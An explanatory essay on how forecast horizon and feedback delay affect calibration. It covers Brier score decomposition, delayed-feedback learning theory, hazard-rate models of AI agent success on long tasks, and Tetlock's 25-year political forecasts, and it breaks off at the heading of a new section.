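# Feedback delay, long horizons and calibration

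## What calibration is and how time can affect it

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a judge states and how often the events happen. The judge may be a person, a statistical model or an AI system. The psychologists Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) called people well calibrated if, over the long run, the share of correct answers among those they assign a given probability equals that probability. Weather forecasters have measured calibration since the mid-twentieth century. Machine-learning researchers took a strong interest in it after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that newer networks were more accurate than those of a decade earlier, but that their confidence was well above their accuracy.

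The suspicion that calibration suffers when the outcome is a long way off combines three possibilities: forecasts of the distant future may be less accurate, confidence may stay high while accuracy drops, and judges may learn slowly because they find out late whether they were right. A forecaster can be inaccurate about the distant future and still be perfectly calibrated, and the standard scores make it possible to tell these cases apart.

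### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A single judgment made with less than complete certainty cannot show whether a judge is calibrated. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance misses by 0.3 if it happens and by 0.7 if it does not, and neither result proves that 70% was wrong. If the judge gives ten events a 70% chance and seven happen, the results match the stated probability exactly. The same limit applies to large questions. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead. It notes that nobody can know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller, because those years happened only once.

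To measure calibration, researchers group many judgments by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference between the two, weighted by group size. Suppose a judge is 90% confident in half of their answers and gets 70% of those right, and is 60% confident in the other half and gets 60% of those right. The differences are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

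Overconfidence means being right less often than one's stated confidence implies. In numerical estimates, it produces error ranges that are too narrow, such as "90%" ranges that contain the true value only 60% of the time. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found overconfidence in AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps. They gave the agents 100 programming tasks and had the same underlying model review each finished solution. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, the reviewers estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the solutions worked.

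A judge who always states the base rate, which is how often a given kind of event happens, will be calibrated and so have a low ECE. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes a data set in which 60% of the items belong to one class. Assigning 60% to every item yields a perfect ECE but no information about any of them. In the nuclear questions that Tetlock and colleagues scored, 5 of the 42 countries or groups on the lists declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years. A forecaster who had said 12% every time would have been calibrated without distinguishing Pakistan from Sweden.

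Calibration does not measure discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) interpreted it, for medical diagnosis, as the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

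AUROC depends only on the order of the judgments, so it can stay poor while calibration improves a lot. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a correction curve to the GPT reviewers' estimates, which reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC had been 0.58, not far above guessing. The curve lowered the estimates without reordering them, so it did not make the reviewers better at telling working solutions from broken ones.

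Comparing near and distant outcomes by ECE also requires care. Lane notes that ECE depends on how the analyst groups the cases and that, for a model of fixed calibration, it shrinks as the number of cases grows. Long-range forecasts with known outcomes are scarce, and a few dozen of them will tend to show a higher ECE than thousands of next-day forecasts even if the two sets are equally well calibrated.

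### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is sensitive to both qualities. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Some authors add the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

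A short derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows how the score comes apart. Take all the occasions on which a judge states the probability p, and let q be the share of those occasions on which the event happens. The average score in this group is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part on the right is the penalty for miscalibration, which is zero when p equals q. Statisticians call the Brier score "proper" because a judge gets the best expected score by stating the probability he or she believes. The second part does not depend on the number the judge gives the group.

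Now let each group k have the weight wₖ, its share of all the judgments, and let b be the base rate over the whole set. Averaging over the groups and rearranging gives

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − b)² + b(1 − b).

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973. The first term, usually called "reliability", measures miscalibration, so a high value is bad. The second term, resolution, measures discrimination. It grows as the groups' success rates spread out from the base rate, and it lowers the score. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the events and is largest when they happen half the time. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an equivalent reading that is easier to remember. Uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the base rate. The miscalibration term is the improvement the judge would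 get by replacing each stated probability with the success rate observed for it.

That replacement is often feasible, given enough past cases. Zhu and Ebert, of weather research centres in the United States and Australia, write that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Correction can also make forecasts worse if calibration is the only target. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, used seven image classifiers and a standard set of pictures in 100 categories to re-examine a correction method that had been praised for its low calibration error. The method cut the miscalibration term by more than 90%, but it also more than doubled the Brier score and reduced the share of pictures classified correctly from 77.5% to 48.3%.

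The uncertainty term makes it misleading to compare raw Brier scores across horizons. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) compares the terms only within a data set, because data sets with different base rates have different uncertainty. The base rate also changes with the horizon for questions of the form "will this happen within so many years?", since it rises as the window widens. One of the 42 nuclear questions came true within 5 years and five within 25. A forecaster who gave the correct base rate for every question would have scored about 0.02 at 5 years and 0.10 at 25. The 25-year score is more than four times worse, even though the forecaster has perfect calibration and no discrimination at both horizons.

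### One forecaster at two horizons

A forecaster answers 100 yes-or-no questions about the near future, 50 with "yes" and 50 with "no", always with 80% confidence. She is right on 40 of the 50 in each group, so she is perfectly calibrated. Her Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

She then answers 100 similar questions about the distant future and gets only 60 right. If she lowers her confidence to 60%, she scores 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she keeps saying 80%, she scores 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28.

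| Horizon and stated confidence | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, 80% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Distant, 60% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Distant, 80% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The Brier score worsens by 0.12 between the first row and the last. Of this, 0.08 comes from events becoming harder to predict, which the table shows as lost resolution, and she could not have avoided it by stating different probabilities. The other 0.04 is the square of the gap between 80% and 60%, and arises entirely because she did not lower her confidence. AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.60 whichever confidence she states, so a study that reported only AUROC would miss her overconfidence. The Brier score also worsens whether or not she lowers her confidence, so on its own it would not show whether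 she had lost resolution, calibration or both.

The loss of resolution is expected in theory, because a forecaster generally knows less about what bears on a distant event than on a near one. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that better information raises resolution, for a suitable definition of "better informed". Patton and Timmermann (2012), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, derive a matching pattern for numerical forecasts. As the horizon lengthens, a rational forecaster's average squared error should rise and the average squared forecast should fall, so the forecasts should become less bold, as they do when the forecaster in the example moves from 80% to 60%. Breitung and Knüppel (2017), in *How far can we forecast?*, test for the horizon beyond which a forecast's errors vary as much as the outcome itself, so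 that the forecast is of no use. For the yes-or-no questions above, she would reach that horizon when she could do no better than say 50% every time and score 0.25.

So a distant outcome must usually be harder to predict, but a judge can always stay well calibrated by forecasting the base rate.

Falling back on the base rate requires a decent estimate of it, and over long periods that estimate is itself a forecast. Tetlock and colleagues concede that their base-rate benchmark had an unfair advantage, since it used the frequencies of the following 25 years, which no one could have known in 1988 or 1997. The miscalibration penalty for a wrong estimate is the square of the gap between the estimated and actual rates. In the same project, 9 of 40 questions about changes to national borders came true within 25 years. A forecaster who had applied the 12% rate of the nuclear questions to borders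 would have received a small penalty, about 0.01 Brier points, despite putting the risk at roughly half its actual level.

### Forecast horizon and feedback delay

The forecast horizon is the time, or the number of steps, between a judgment and the outcome it is about. Feedback delay is the time between a judgment and when the judge learns whether it was right. An expert who estimated in 1997 the chance that Iran would declare itself a nuclear power within 25 years faced both a long horizon and a long delay, because the estimate covered events up to 2022 and could not be fully checked until then.

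A doctor might estimate, at the end of a shift, the chance that a patient will be worse by morning, and never hear what happened. The horizon is only one night, but the feedback delay is endless. The doctor has fresh information and may well be accurate, but she can't tell whether the patients she gives an 80% chance of getting worse do so 80% of the time or 60%.

In real time, the feedback delay cannot be shorter than the forecast horizon, so feedback on distant forecasts is always late, while feedback on near forecasts may never come. Records of real forecasts therefore tend to mix the effects of horizon and delay. An experimenter can separate them by withholding the results of short-range forecasts. Old data also make it possible to combine a long horizon with immediate feedback, since a model that sees history only up to 1990 can predict 2015 and receive the answer at once.

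Feedback matters even for an ideally rational judge. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the theorems on when a judge with consistent probabilities should expect to be calibrated. A judge who knows all earlier outcomes before making each new judgment should always expect to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, and for a set of events whose order makes no difference, the judge should expect it only if they regard the events as independent.

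Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and the judge has no idea which. The rational probability of heads on the first toss is 50%. A judge who sees each result will soon move close to the right figure. A judge who must forecast a thousand tosses without seeing any results has to say 50% for each, despite knowing that the share of heads will be far from half. Each toss has a horizon of only a few seconds, so the miscalibration comes entirely from the missing feedback. Forecasts about world politics or technology may be more like these tosses than like independent draws, because one unknown condition can push many outcomes the same way.

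Time could thus harm calibration in several ways. Accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, and confidence may not fall with it. When results come late, a judge may have too few outcomes to learn from. Memory may also distort what the judge learns, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was (hindsight bias). When much has happened between a judgment and its result, the causes may be unclear, so the judge cannot tell which earlier judgment or action to correct. Researchers call this difficulty credit assignment.

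## Theory: why delay should make calibration harder to learn

The simplest theoretical reason to expect delay to harm calibration is that judges must wait longer for enough results to reveal their errors. If a judge's 80% forecasts come true only 70% of the time, it takes many results to tell the gap from bad luck. There are three other reasons: credit assignment is harder, small errors compound over many steps, and learners who get late feedback face proven limits on how fast they can improve.

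### Scarce outcomes

Suppose the judge makes n independent forecasts of 80%. If she is calibrated, the share that comes true will vary around 0.8 with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). If the real rate is 70%, the share will vary around 0.7 with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). The usual two-sided test at the 5% level finds her miscalibrated when the observed share lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from 0.8. For that test to have an 80% chance of catching her, she needs

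n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.1]² ≈ 137 forecasts.

A smaller fault takes longer to find. If 75% of her 80% forecasts come true, the same calculation gives about 530.

A judge who makes one such forecast a day, and learns the result the same day, has 137 results in four and a half months. At one forecast a month, collecting them takes more than 11 years, and at one a year, 137 years. All 137 must be forecasts of about 80%, so a judge who uses ten levels of confidence needs a comparable number at each.

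These waits depend on the rate at which results arrive, which is different from the delay. Someone who forecasts every day about events a year ahead gets no results for the first year, then one a day, so she has 137 results after about 500 days. She could also make all 137 forecasts on one day and get every result a year later. If the outcomes were independent, a long delay would add only a single wait at the start.

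Outcomes that share a long waiting period are rarely independent, since the same recession or war can affect most of them. If the outcomes of n forecasts have an average correlation r with each other, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent outcomes. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 137 forecasts carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and adding more forecasts can't raise that number above ten. If a judge makes 20 forecasts a year, and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1 within each year and none between years, she needs about 400 forecasts over 20 years to learn as much as she would from seven years of independent outcomes.

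*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) gives an extreme example. A forecaster predicts one flip of a fair coin once, a second flip ten times, a third a hundred times and so on, and sees each result only after making all her forecasts about that flip. She correctly gives heads a 50% chance every time. But the latest flip always accounts for more than nine tenths of her forecasts, so each time a result comes in, either more than 90% or less than 10% of all her forecasts so far were for flips that landed heads. Her record therefore looks badly calibrated however long she continues, even though every probability she stated was correct.

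The argument from scarcity is sound, but it explains only how soon a judge can find an error, not why she would start out overconfident. An underconfident judge would be just as slow to notice her error.

### Compounding over many steps

Many distant outcomes depend on a long series of smaller ones. If an event has probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance of getting through one period without it is 1 − f. The chance of getting through T periods is (1 − f)^T, so the chance that the event happens at least once is

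1 − (1 − f)^T.

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. (They expect less careful forecasters to add the yearly risks, which gives 100%, or to average them, which gives 1%.)

A judge who applies the formula correctly can still go wrong if she starts from the wrong f. Suppose that one failed step ruins a task, and that she believes each step has a 1% chance of failing when the true chance is 2%.

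| Steps | Failure risk she states | Actual failure risk | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 8.7 |
| 69 | 50.0% | 75.2% | 25.2 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 98.2% | 11.6 |
| 500 | 99.3% | almost 100% | 0.7 |

The gap grows to 25 points near step 69 and then shrinks. Doubling a small risk per step roughly squares the chance of success, so if she gives a task a chance s of succeeding, its real chance is about s². The difference, s − s², is greatest when s is one half, so her calibration is worst on tasks she regards as even bets. It improves on longer tasks, but only in absolute terms, because her estimate and the real chance are both close to zero. At 500 steps she gives success about 1 chance in 150, when the real figure is about 1 in 24,000. That error barely affects her Brier score, but it would matter to anyone betting at long odds.

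The same example shows how much a learner gains from seeing each step. By the test used above, she would need to watch about 980 steps to tell a 2% failure rate from a 1% one. If she sees only whether whole 69-step tasks succeed, she needs 29 tasks, which is about 2,000 steps when every task runs to its end.

A judge whose average f is right can also get the compounded risk wrong. Suppose the risk per step is either zero or 2%, with equal probability, and stays constant. The average is 1%, and putting 1% into the formula gives a 50% risk of failure within 69 steps. The correct figure is 37.6%, the average of 0% and 75.2%. This matters for the best-known attempt to apply the compounding formula to AI agents.

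### The half-life model of AI agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined how agents' success varies with task length. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts each agent's success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). An agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

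In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. An agent may have a constant "hazard rate", meaning that it runs the same risk of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length. If its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is h minutes, its chance of completing a task of t minutes is 2^(−t/h), so doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour ones. This pattern would arise if a task were a chain of independent subtasks and the agent could not recover from failing any of them.

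Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, though it has one adjustable number rather than two. It also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons were generally about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which is further from the predicted factor of three.

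In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and accepted a new analysis that fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k). Here s sets the time scale, and the hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. For every model tested, k was below 1. It clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and was about 0.37 for humans.

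If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and a constant hazard, it is 99% reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds and completes 6% of four-hour tasks. With k at 0.6, it is 99% reliable only up to about 3 seconds but completes 20% of four-hour tasks. If k is 0.6, a judge who relies on the half-life rule will therefore be overconfident about short tasks and underconfident about long ones. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on METR's curve, and that the data do not show which is right.

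A falling curve of this kind may be weak evidence about what happens during a task. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of failing each minute on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. If half the tasks of every length are easy, it completes 63% of ten-minute tasks, 47% of 20-minute tasks and 34% of 40-minute tasks. With a single constant hazard across all tasks, doubling the length would square the success rate, so 63% would fall to 39% and 47% to 22%. Success declines more slowly here, even though the hazard on each task is constant, because most of the long tasks the agent completes are easy. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of the kind that seemed to show a declining hazard is equally compatible with a constant or rising one.

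Running the same task twice helps show whether the hazard rises with task length. If the hazard is constant on every task, succeeding twice at a ten-minute task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a 20-minute task of the same kind. In the example, both runs succeed on 47% of ten-minute tasks, which matches the success rate at 20 minutes. If double successes are more common than single successes at twice the length, the hazard rises with length. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found signs of a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in the first release. In the second release, the strictest comparison was possible for five models, and three of them showed signs of a rising hazard.

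That result depends on the assumption that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task of the same kind, and Zhao showed by experiment that this assumption can be false. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic with a checkable answer at every step. Each of 100 chains had a 24-step version and a longer version that added 24 more steps to the same first 24. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

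Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that the risk per step can also change when a model's earlier answers contain errors. They asked models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a table. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, yet its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more errors later. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

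The constant-hazard model is still usable as a rough starting point. But a judge cannot safely use it to turn a record on short tasks into calibrated confidence about long ones, because the curve she can observe does not determine the risk at each stage.

### Credit assignment and temporal-difference learning

Zhao could locate the extra failures in the first 24 steps only because every step had a known answer. If the only feedback had been a final "failed", the 24 steps added in the longer version would have seemed the most likely cause. This is the credit-assignment problem, and it gets worse as the chain grows.

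Suppose a learner is comparing two choices at the first step of a task, and the better one adds half a point on average to the final score. Each step also adds independent random variation with a variance of 1. These variances add up, so the final score has a variance of 1 after one step and 100 after 100 steps, while the effect of the first choice remains half a point. To detect that effect with the same 5% test and 80% power, the learner needs about 63 trials of each choice in a one-step task and about 6,300 in a 100-step task.

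A learner that follows the same rules at every step updates them by adding up one correction per step. Each correction is the same final result multiplied by a term that depends on the choice made at that step. In the simplest case the corrections vary independently, so the variance of their sum grows in proportion to the number of steps, even though the variance of a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed a quarter.

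Temporal-difference learning reduces this noise by using the learner's own later estimates in place of the outcome. Richard Sutton set out the method in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). For example, a project might pass through design, building and testing before it succeeds or fails. For each stage, the learner starts with an estimate of 50% for the chance of success. When the project enters a new stage, the learner moves the previous stage's estimate halfway towards the new stage's estimate. After testing, the learner moves the testing estimate halfway towards 100% if the project succeeds, or towards 0% if it fails.

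| | Design | Building | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After one success | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| After two successes | 50% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| After three successes | 56.3% | 75% | 93.8% |

The first success changes only the testing estimate, because when the attempt passed through the earlier stages, the estimate for each next stage was still 50%. On the second attempt, the building estimate moves towards the testing estimate, which is now 75%, and on the third, the design estimate changes too. Information therefore travels back one stage per attempt, which is slow when there are hundreds of stages.

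Eligibility traces speed this up. Each stage has a trace, a number that is set to 1 when the project enters the stage and multiplied by a fixed factor at every later move. When a surprise occurs, the learner corrects all the stages at once, in proportion to their traces. With a factor of one half, the traces at the end of the first project are 1 for testing, 0.5 for building and 0.25 for design. The surprise is 50 points and the learner applies half of it, so testing rises by 25 points, building by 12.5 and design by 6.25. A factor of zero gives the table above. With a factor of one, the traces don't fade and all three estimates rise to 75%, as they would if the learner waited for the final result and moved every estimate halfway towards it.

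The choice of fading factor is therefore a trade-off, because learning from the next estimate is less noisy than learning from the final result but passes on any error in that estimate. If the learner estimates that 90% of projects in testing succeed, and the real figure is 60%, its building and design estimates will also drift towards 90% until enough results have corrected the testing estimate. An impatient learner's estimates can therefore agree with each other long before they are calibrated. Estimates in a simple table like this one do settle on the true rates over many repetitions if the corrections gradually get smaller. Developers of language-model agents use more elaborate methods to assign credit over long tasks.

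A judge can be calibrated about final outcomes without solving the credit-assignment problem. If half the projects to which she gives an 80% chance of success fail, she can lower that figure to 50% even if she doesn't know why they fail. She needs to assign credit to learn which of her beliefs about the stages was wrong, or to tell which projects will succeed.

### Learning from late results

Computer scientists have studied late feedback as a game of many rounds. In each round the learner makes a forecast or picks an action, suffers a loss, and finds out the result some rounds later. Its "regret" is its total loss minus the total loss of the single strategy that would have done best over all the rounds. If average regret per round shrinks to zero, the learner eventually does as well as that strategy. In "stochastic" problems the outcomes are independent draws from fixed probabilities. In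 "adversarial" problems the outcomes can be any sequence, including one chosen to defeat the learner.

Weinberger and Ordentlich solved the adversarial case for a fixed delay in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (2002). If each result arrives too late to inform the next d forecasts, the best strategy is to run d + 1 copies of an ordinary learner and let them take turns. Each copy has its last result by the time its turn comes again, so it learns as if there were no delay, but from only 1/(d + 1) of the data.

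For many problems, the best achievable regret without delay grows like the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the regret over 10,000 rounds is then about 100. With d = 99, there are 100 copies, each of which plays 100 rounds and has a regret of about 10, so the total is about 1,000, ten times the regret without delay. The learner needs a million rounds to reach the average regret it would have had after 10,000 rounds without delay.

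No method can avoid this in the worst case, because an adversary can keep the outcome the same for 100 rounds at a time. The learner must then make all 100 forecasts in a block before it sees the first result, so each block amounts to a single round with 100 times the stake. Results that arrive late and move together provide less evidence than their number suggests, which is also why 137 forecasts about the same year were only as informative as nine independent ones.

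Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, extended the analysis to delays that vary. Their learner reuses any copy that has received the result of its latest forecast, and creates a new copy when all the existing ones are still waiting. The effect of delay depends on the largest number of results outstanding at one time. An economist who makes one forecast a year about events five years ahead has only about five outstanding, while an advertising system that learns within minutes whether users clicked may have thousands.

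They also showed that delay does much less harm in stochastic problems. If an action's results are independent draws from fixed probabilities, it doesn't matter which draws the learner sees or in what order, so the learner can queue results as they arrive and use them as though they were fresh. Delay adds regret only through the actions the learner takes while it lacks results. Suppose one of two actions is worse by 0.1 per round, and at most 99 results for it are ever outstanding. Delay then adds at most about 10 to the total regret, whether the game lasts 10,000 rounds or a million. Similarly, the daily forecaster with independent outcomes has to wait only once.

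Newer regret bounds for choosing among actions are also sums when outcomes are adversarial. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the extra term grows with the length of the game in this case, but not when outcomes are stochastic.

Similar guarantees exist for calibration, which is a different property from low regret. Without delay, a forecaster who chooses her probabilities partly at random can become calibrated whatever the sequence of outcomes. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) notes that with the classical methods the total calibration error after T rounds is on the order of T^(2/3), and it slightly improves on that rate. At the classical rate, again ignoring constants, the average error in the worst case falls only to 0.1 after a thousand rounds and to 0.01 after a million, even when every outcome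 is revealed immediately.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) add delay to the problem in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*. They consider a doctor who estimates each patient's chance of having a disease and learns the truth only at a follow-up visit, which may come at any time, while new patients keep arriving. They require multicalibration, which means that the doctor's errors must not be systematically related to any of a chosen set of features of the patient and the forecast. In their worked example, the total error is at most proportional to √(T + D), where D is the sum of all the delays. With a constant delay of 99 rounds, that is √(100T), again ten times worse than without delay, but the average error still shrinks to zero. This guarantee holds as long as D grows more slowly than T². It no longer holds if delays lengthen in proportion to the number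 of forecasts, as they might for someone who keeps asking about more and more distant events.

The repeated coins of Garrabrant and colleagues are an example. Someone who always bets on heads will beat the correct forecast of 50% about half the time, because each new coin outweighs all the earlier ones. No learner that compares itself with such gamblers can bring its average regret down to zero. But Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a learner that ends up making the right forecasts, as long as one of the forecasters it consults already does. It compares forecasters only on a thinned-out series of questions, each of which they answered after learning the result of the one before. With the coins, more than a million forecasts yield seven such questions. Delay can therefore make learning uselessly slow, particularly when many outcomes depend on one unknown, but it does not by itself make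 calibration impossible.

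## Track records of forecasts about single events

The theory explains why people might be slow to correct their confidence about distant events, but only records of real forecasts can show whether people are badly calibrated. Good records are scarce. A usable forecast needs a precise meaning, a stated probability and a known outcome.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed old forecasts of ten years or more to find out how far to trust such forecasts, and learned little. Many were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody could measure their calibration. There was seldom a simple benchmark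 to compare the forecasts with, which made it hard to tell whether forecasters were skilled or had chosen easy questions. Few of the exercises included a plan to check the answers, so forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

### Forecasts of up to 25 years in world politics

The main exception comes from Expert Political Judgment, a project in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probability forecasts from specialists and well-educated generalists. Most of the forecasts had horizons of one to five years. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", though Open Philanthropy found the drop in the published scores smaller than it had expected from that claim. The project also collected 25-year forecasts, but only as a sideline, because few people expected to find any skill at that range.

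Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts once the last outcomes were known. Thirteen people had taken part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons. Of the 34 who took part in 1997, 11 were specialists in nuclear proliferation and nine in border conflicts. Both sets of forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also judged 40 possible border changes, either through secession or between neighbouring states. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in multiples of 10%.

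| Questions | Horizon | Came true | Brier score, specialists | Brier score, others | Average bias, all forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | +2 points |
| Nuclear | 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | +6 points |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | −3 points |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | −1 point |
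| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | −3 points |

The Brier scores get worse at longer horizons, but so does the score of someone who always states the correct base rate. On the border questions, that benchmark scores 0.09 at 5 years, 0.11 at 10 and 0.17 at 25. The forecasters beat it by about a third at 5 and 10 years but by only about an eighth at 25, so they had lost much of their ability to tell fragile borders from stable ones. The nuclear questions showed no such decline, and the specialists scored 0.05 at 25 years, half the benchmark's 0.10.

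With all horizons combined, the miscalibration term was 0.002 for specialists and 0.003 for the others on nuclear questions, and 0.002 for both groups on borders. These figures correspond to a typical gap of about five percentage points between stated and actual rates. The rest of the Brier score, which the researchers call refinement (uncertainty minus resolution), was far larger, at 0.032 for specialists and 0.054 for the others on nuclear questions, and at least 0.09 on borders. Almost all the error therefore came from not knowing which countries would change. The nuclear specialists' advantage was also mostly in discrimination, with a resolution of 0.046 against 0.023 for the others.

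A low miscalibration term is easy to get on questions like these. The researchers told people to round any risk below 5% down to zero, and 65% of answers were zero. Since the events were rare, someone who answered zero to every nuclear question would have had a miscalibration term of only 0.006.

Pooling the horizons can also hide errors. If the events that people called 30% likely happened 20% of the time at 5 years and 40% of the time at 25, and the two groups were the same size, the pooled record would look perfectly calibrated. Tetlock and colleagues do not report the miscalibration term for each horizon, but it can't be smaller than the square of the average bias. The non-specialists overestimated nuclear risk by 6 points at 25 years, so their miscalibration there was at least 0.0036, compared with lower limits of about 0.001 at 5 years and zero at 10. This is only weak evidence of worse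 calibration at the longest range, since the true values may be well above these limits. On borders, the average bias was no larger at 25 years than at 5.

Even the 6-point bias depends on very few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea made all the nuclear declarations. The average overestimate at 25 years would have been about 11 points if North Korea had never tested a weapon, and about 1 point if Iran had joined the three in declaring itself a nuclear power.

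### Do people compound risk over time?

In the same forecasts, people raised their estimates by an average of 4 percentage points when the window grew from 5 to 10 years, and by 8 more when it grew to 25. Tetlock and colleagues compared these answers with the compounding formula, under which a 20% risk over 5 years becomes 36% over 10 and 67% over 25. The answers differed from the formula by 8 points on average, and from the sum of the risks by 10. Most people who began at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than the formula requires. This finding rests on a minority of the answers, because people who began at zero could not fall short of the formula, which keeps a zero risk at zero.

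The nuclear specialists came closer to the formula than the others, and the 1997 estimates for the use of a nuclear weapon in combat illustrate the difference. (Only the 10-year and 25-year estimates have been settled so far.)

| Chance of nuclear use within | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' average | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Compounding from their 10-year figure | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
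| Others' average | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Compounding from their 10-year figure | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The researchers suggest that people anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little. The formula also assumes a constant risk, which may be wrong, but they doubt that this explains the results for 1997 to 2022. The border questions give some reason to take that explanation more seriously. About 10% of the borders changed within five years, which compounds to 41% over 25 years, but only 23% changed. Part of the gap arises because some borders were much more fragile than others, and applying the formula to their average risk exaggerates the long-run risk. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who knew the five-year rate and compounded it would have been badly overconfident that borders would change. Raising estimates too little over longer horizons can also offset a first estimate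 that was too high, so an incoherent set of forecasts may still be well calibrated at 25 years.

### The Good Judgment Project

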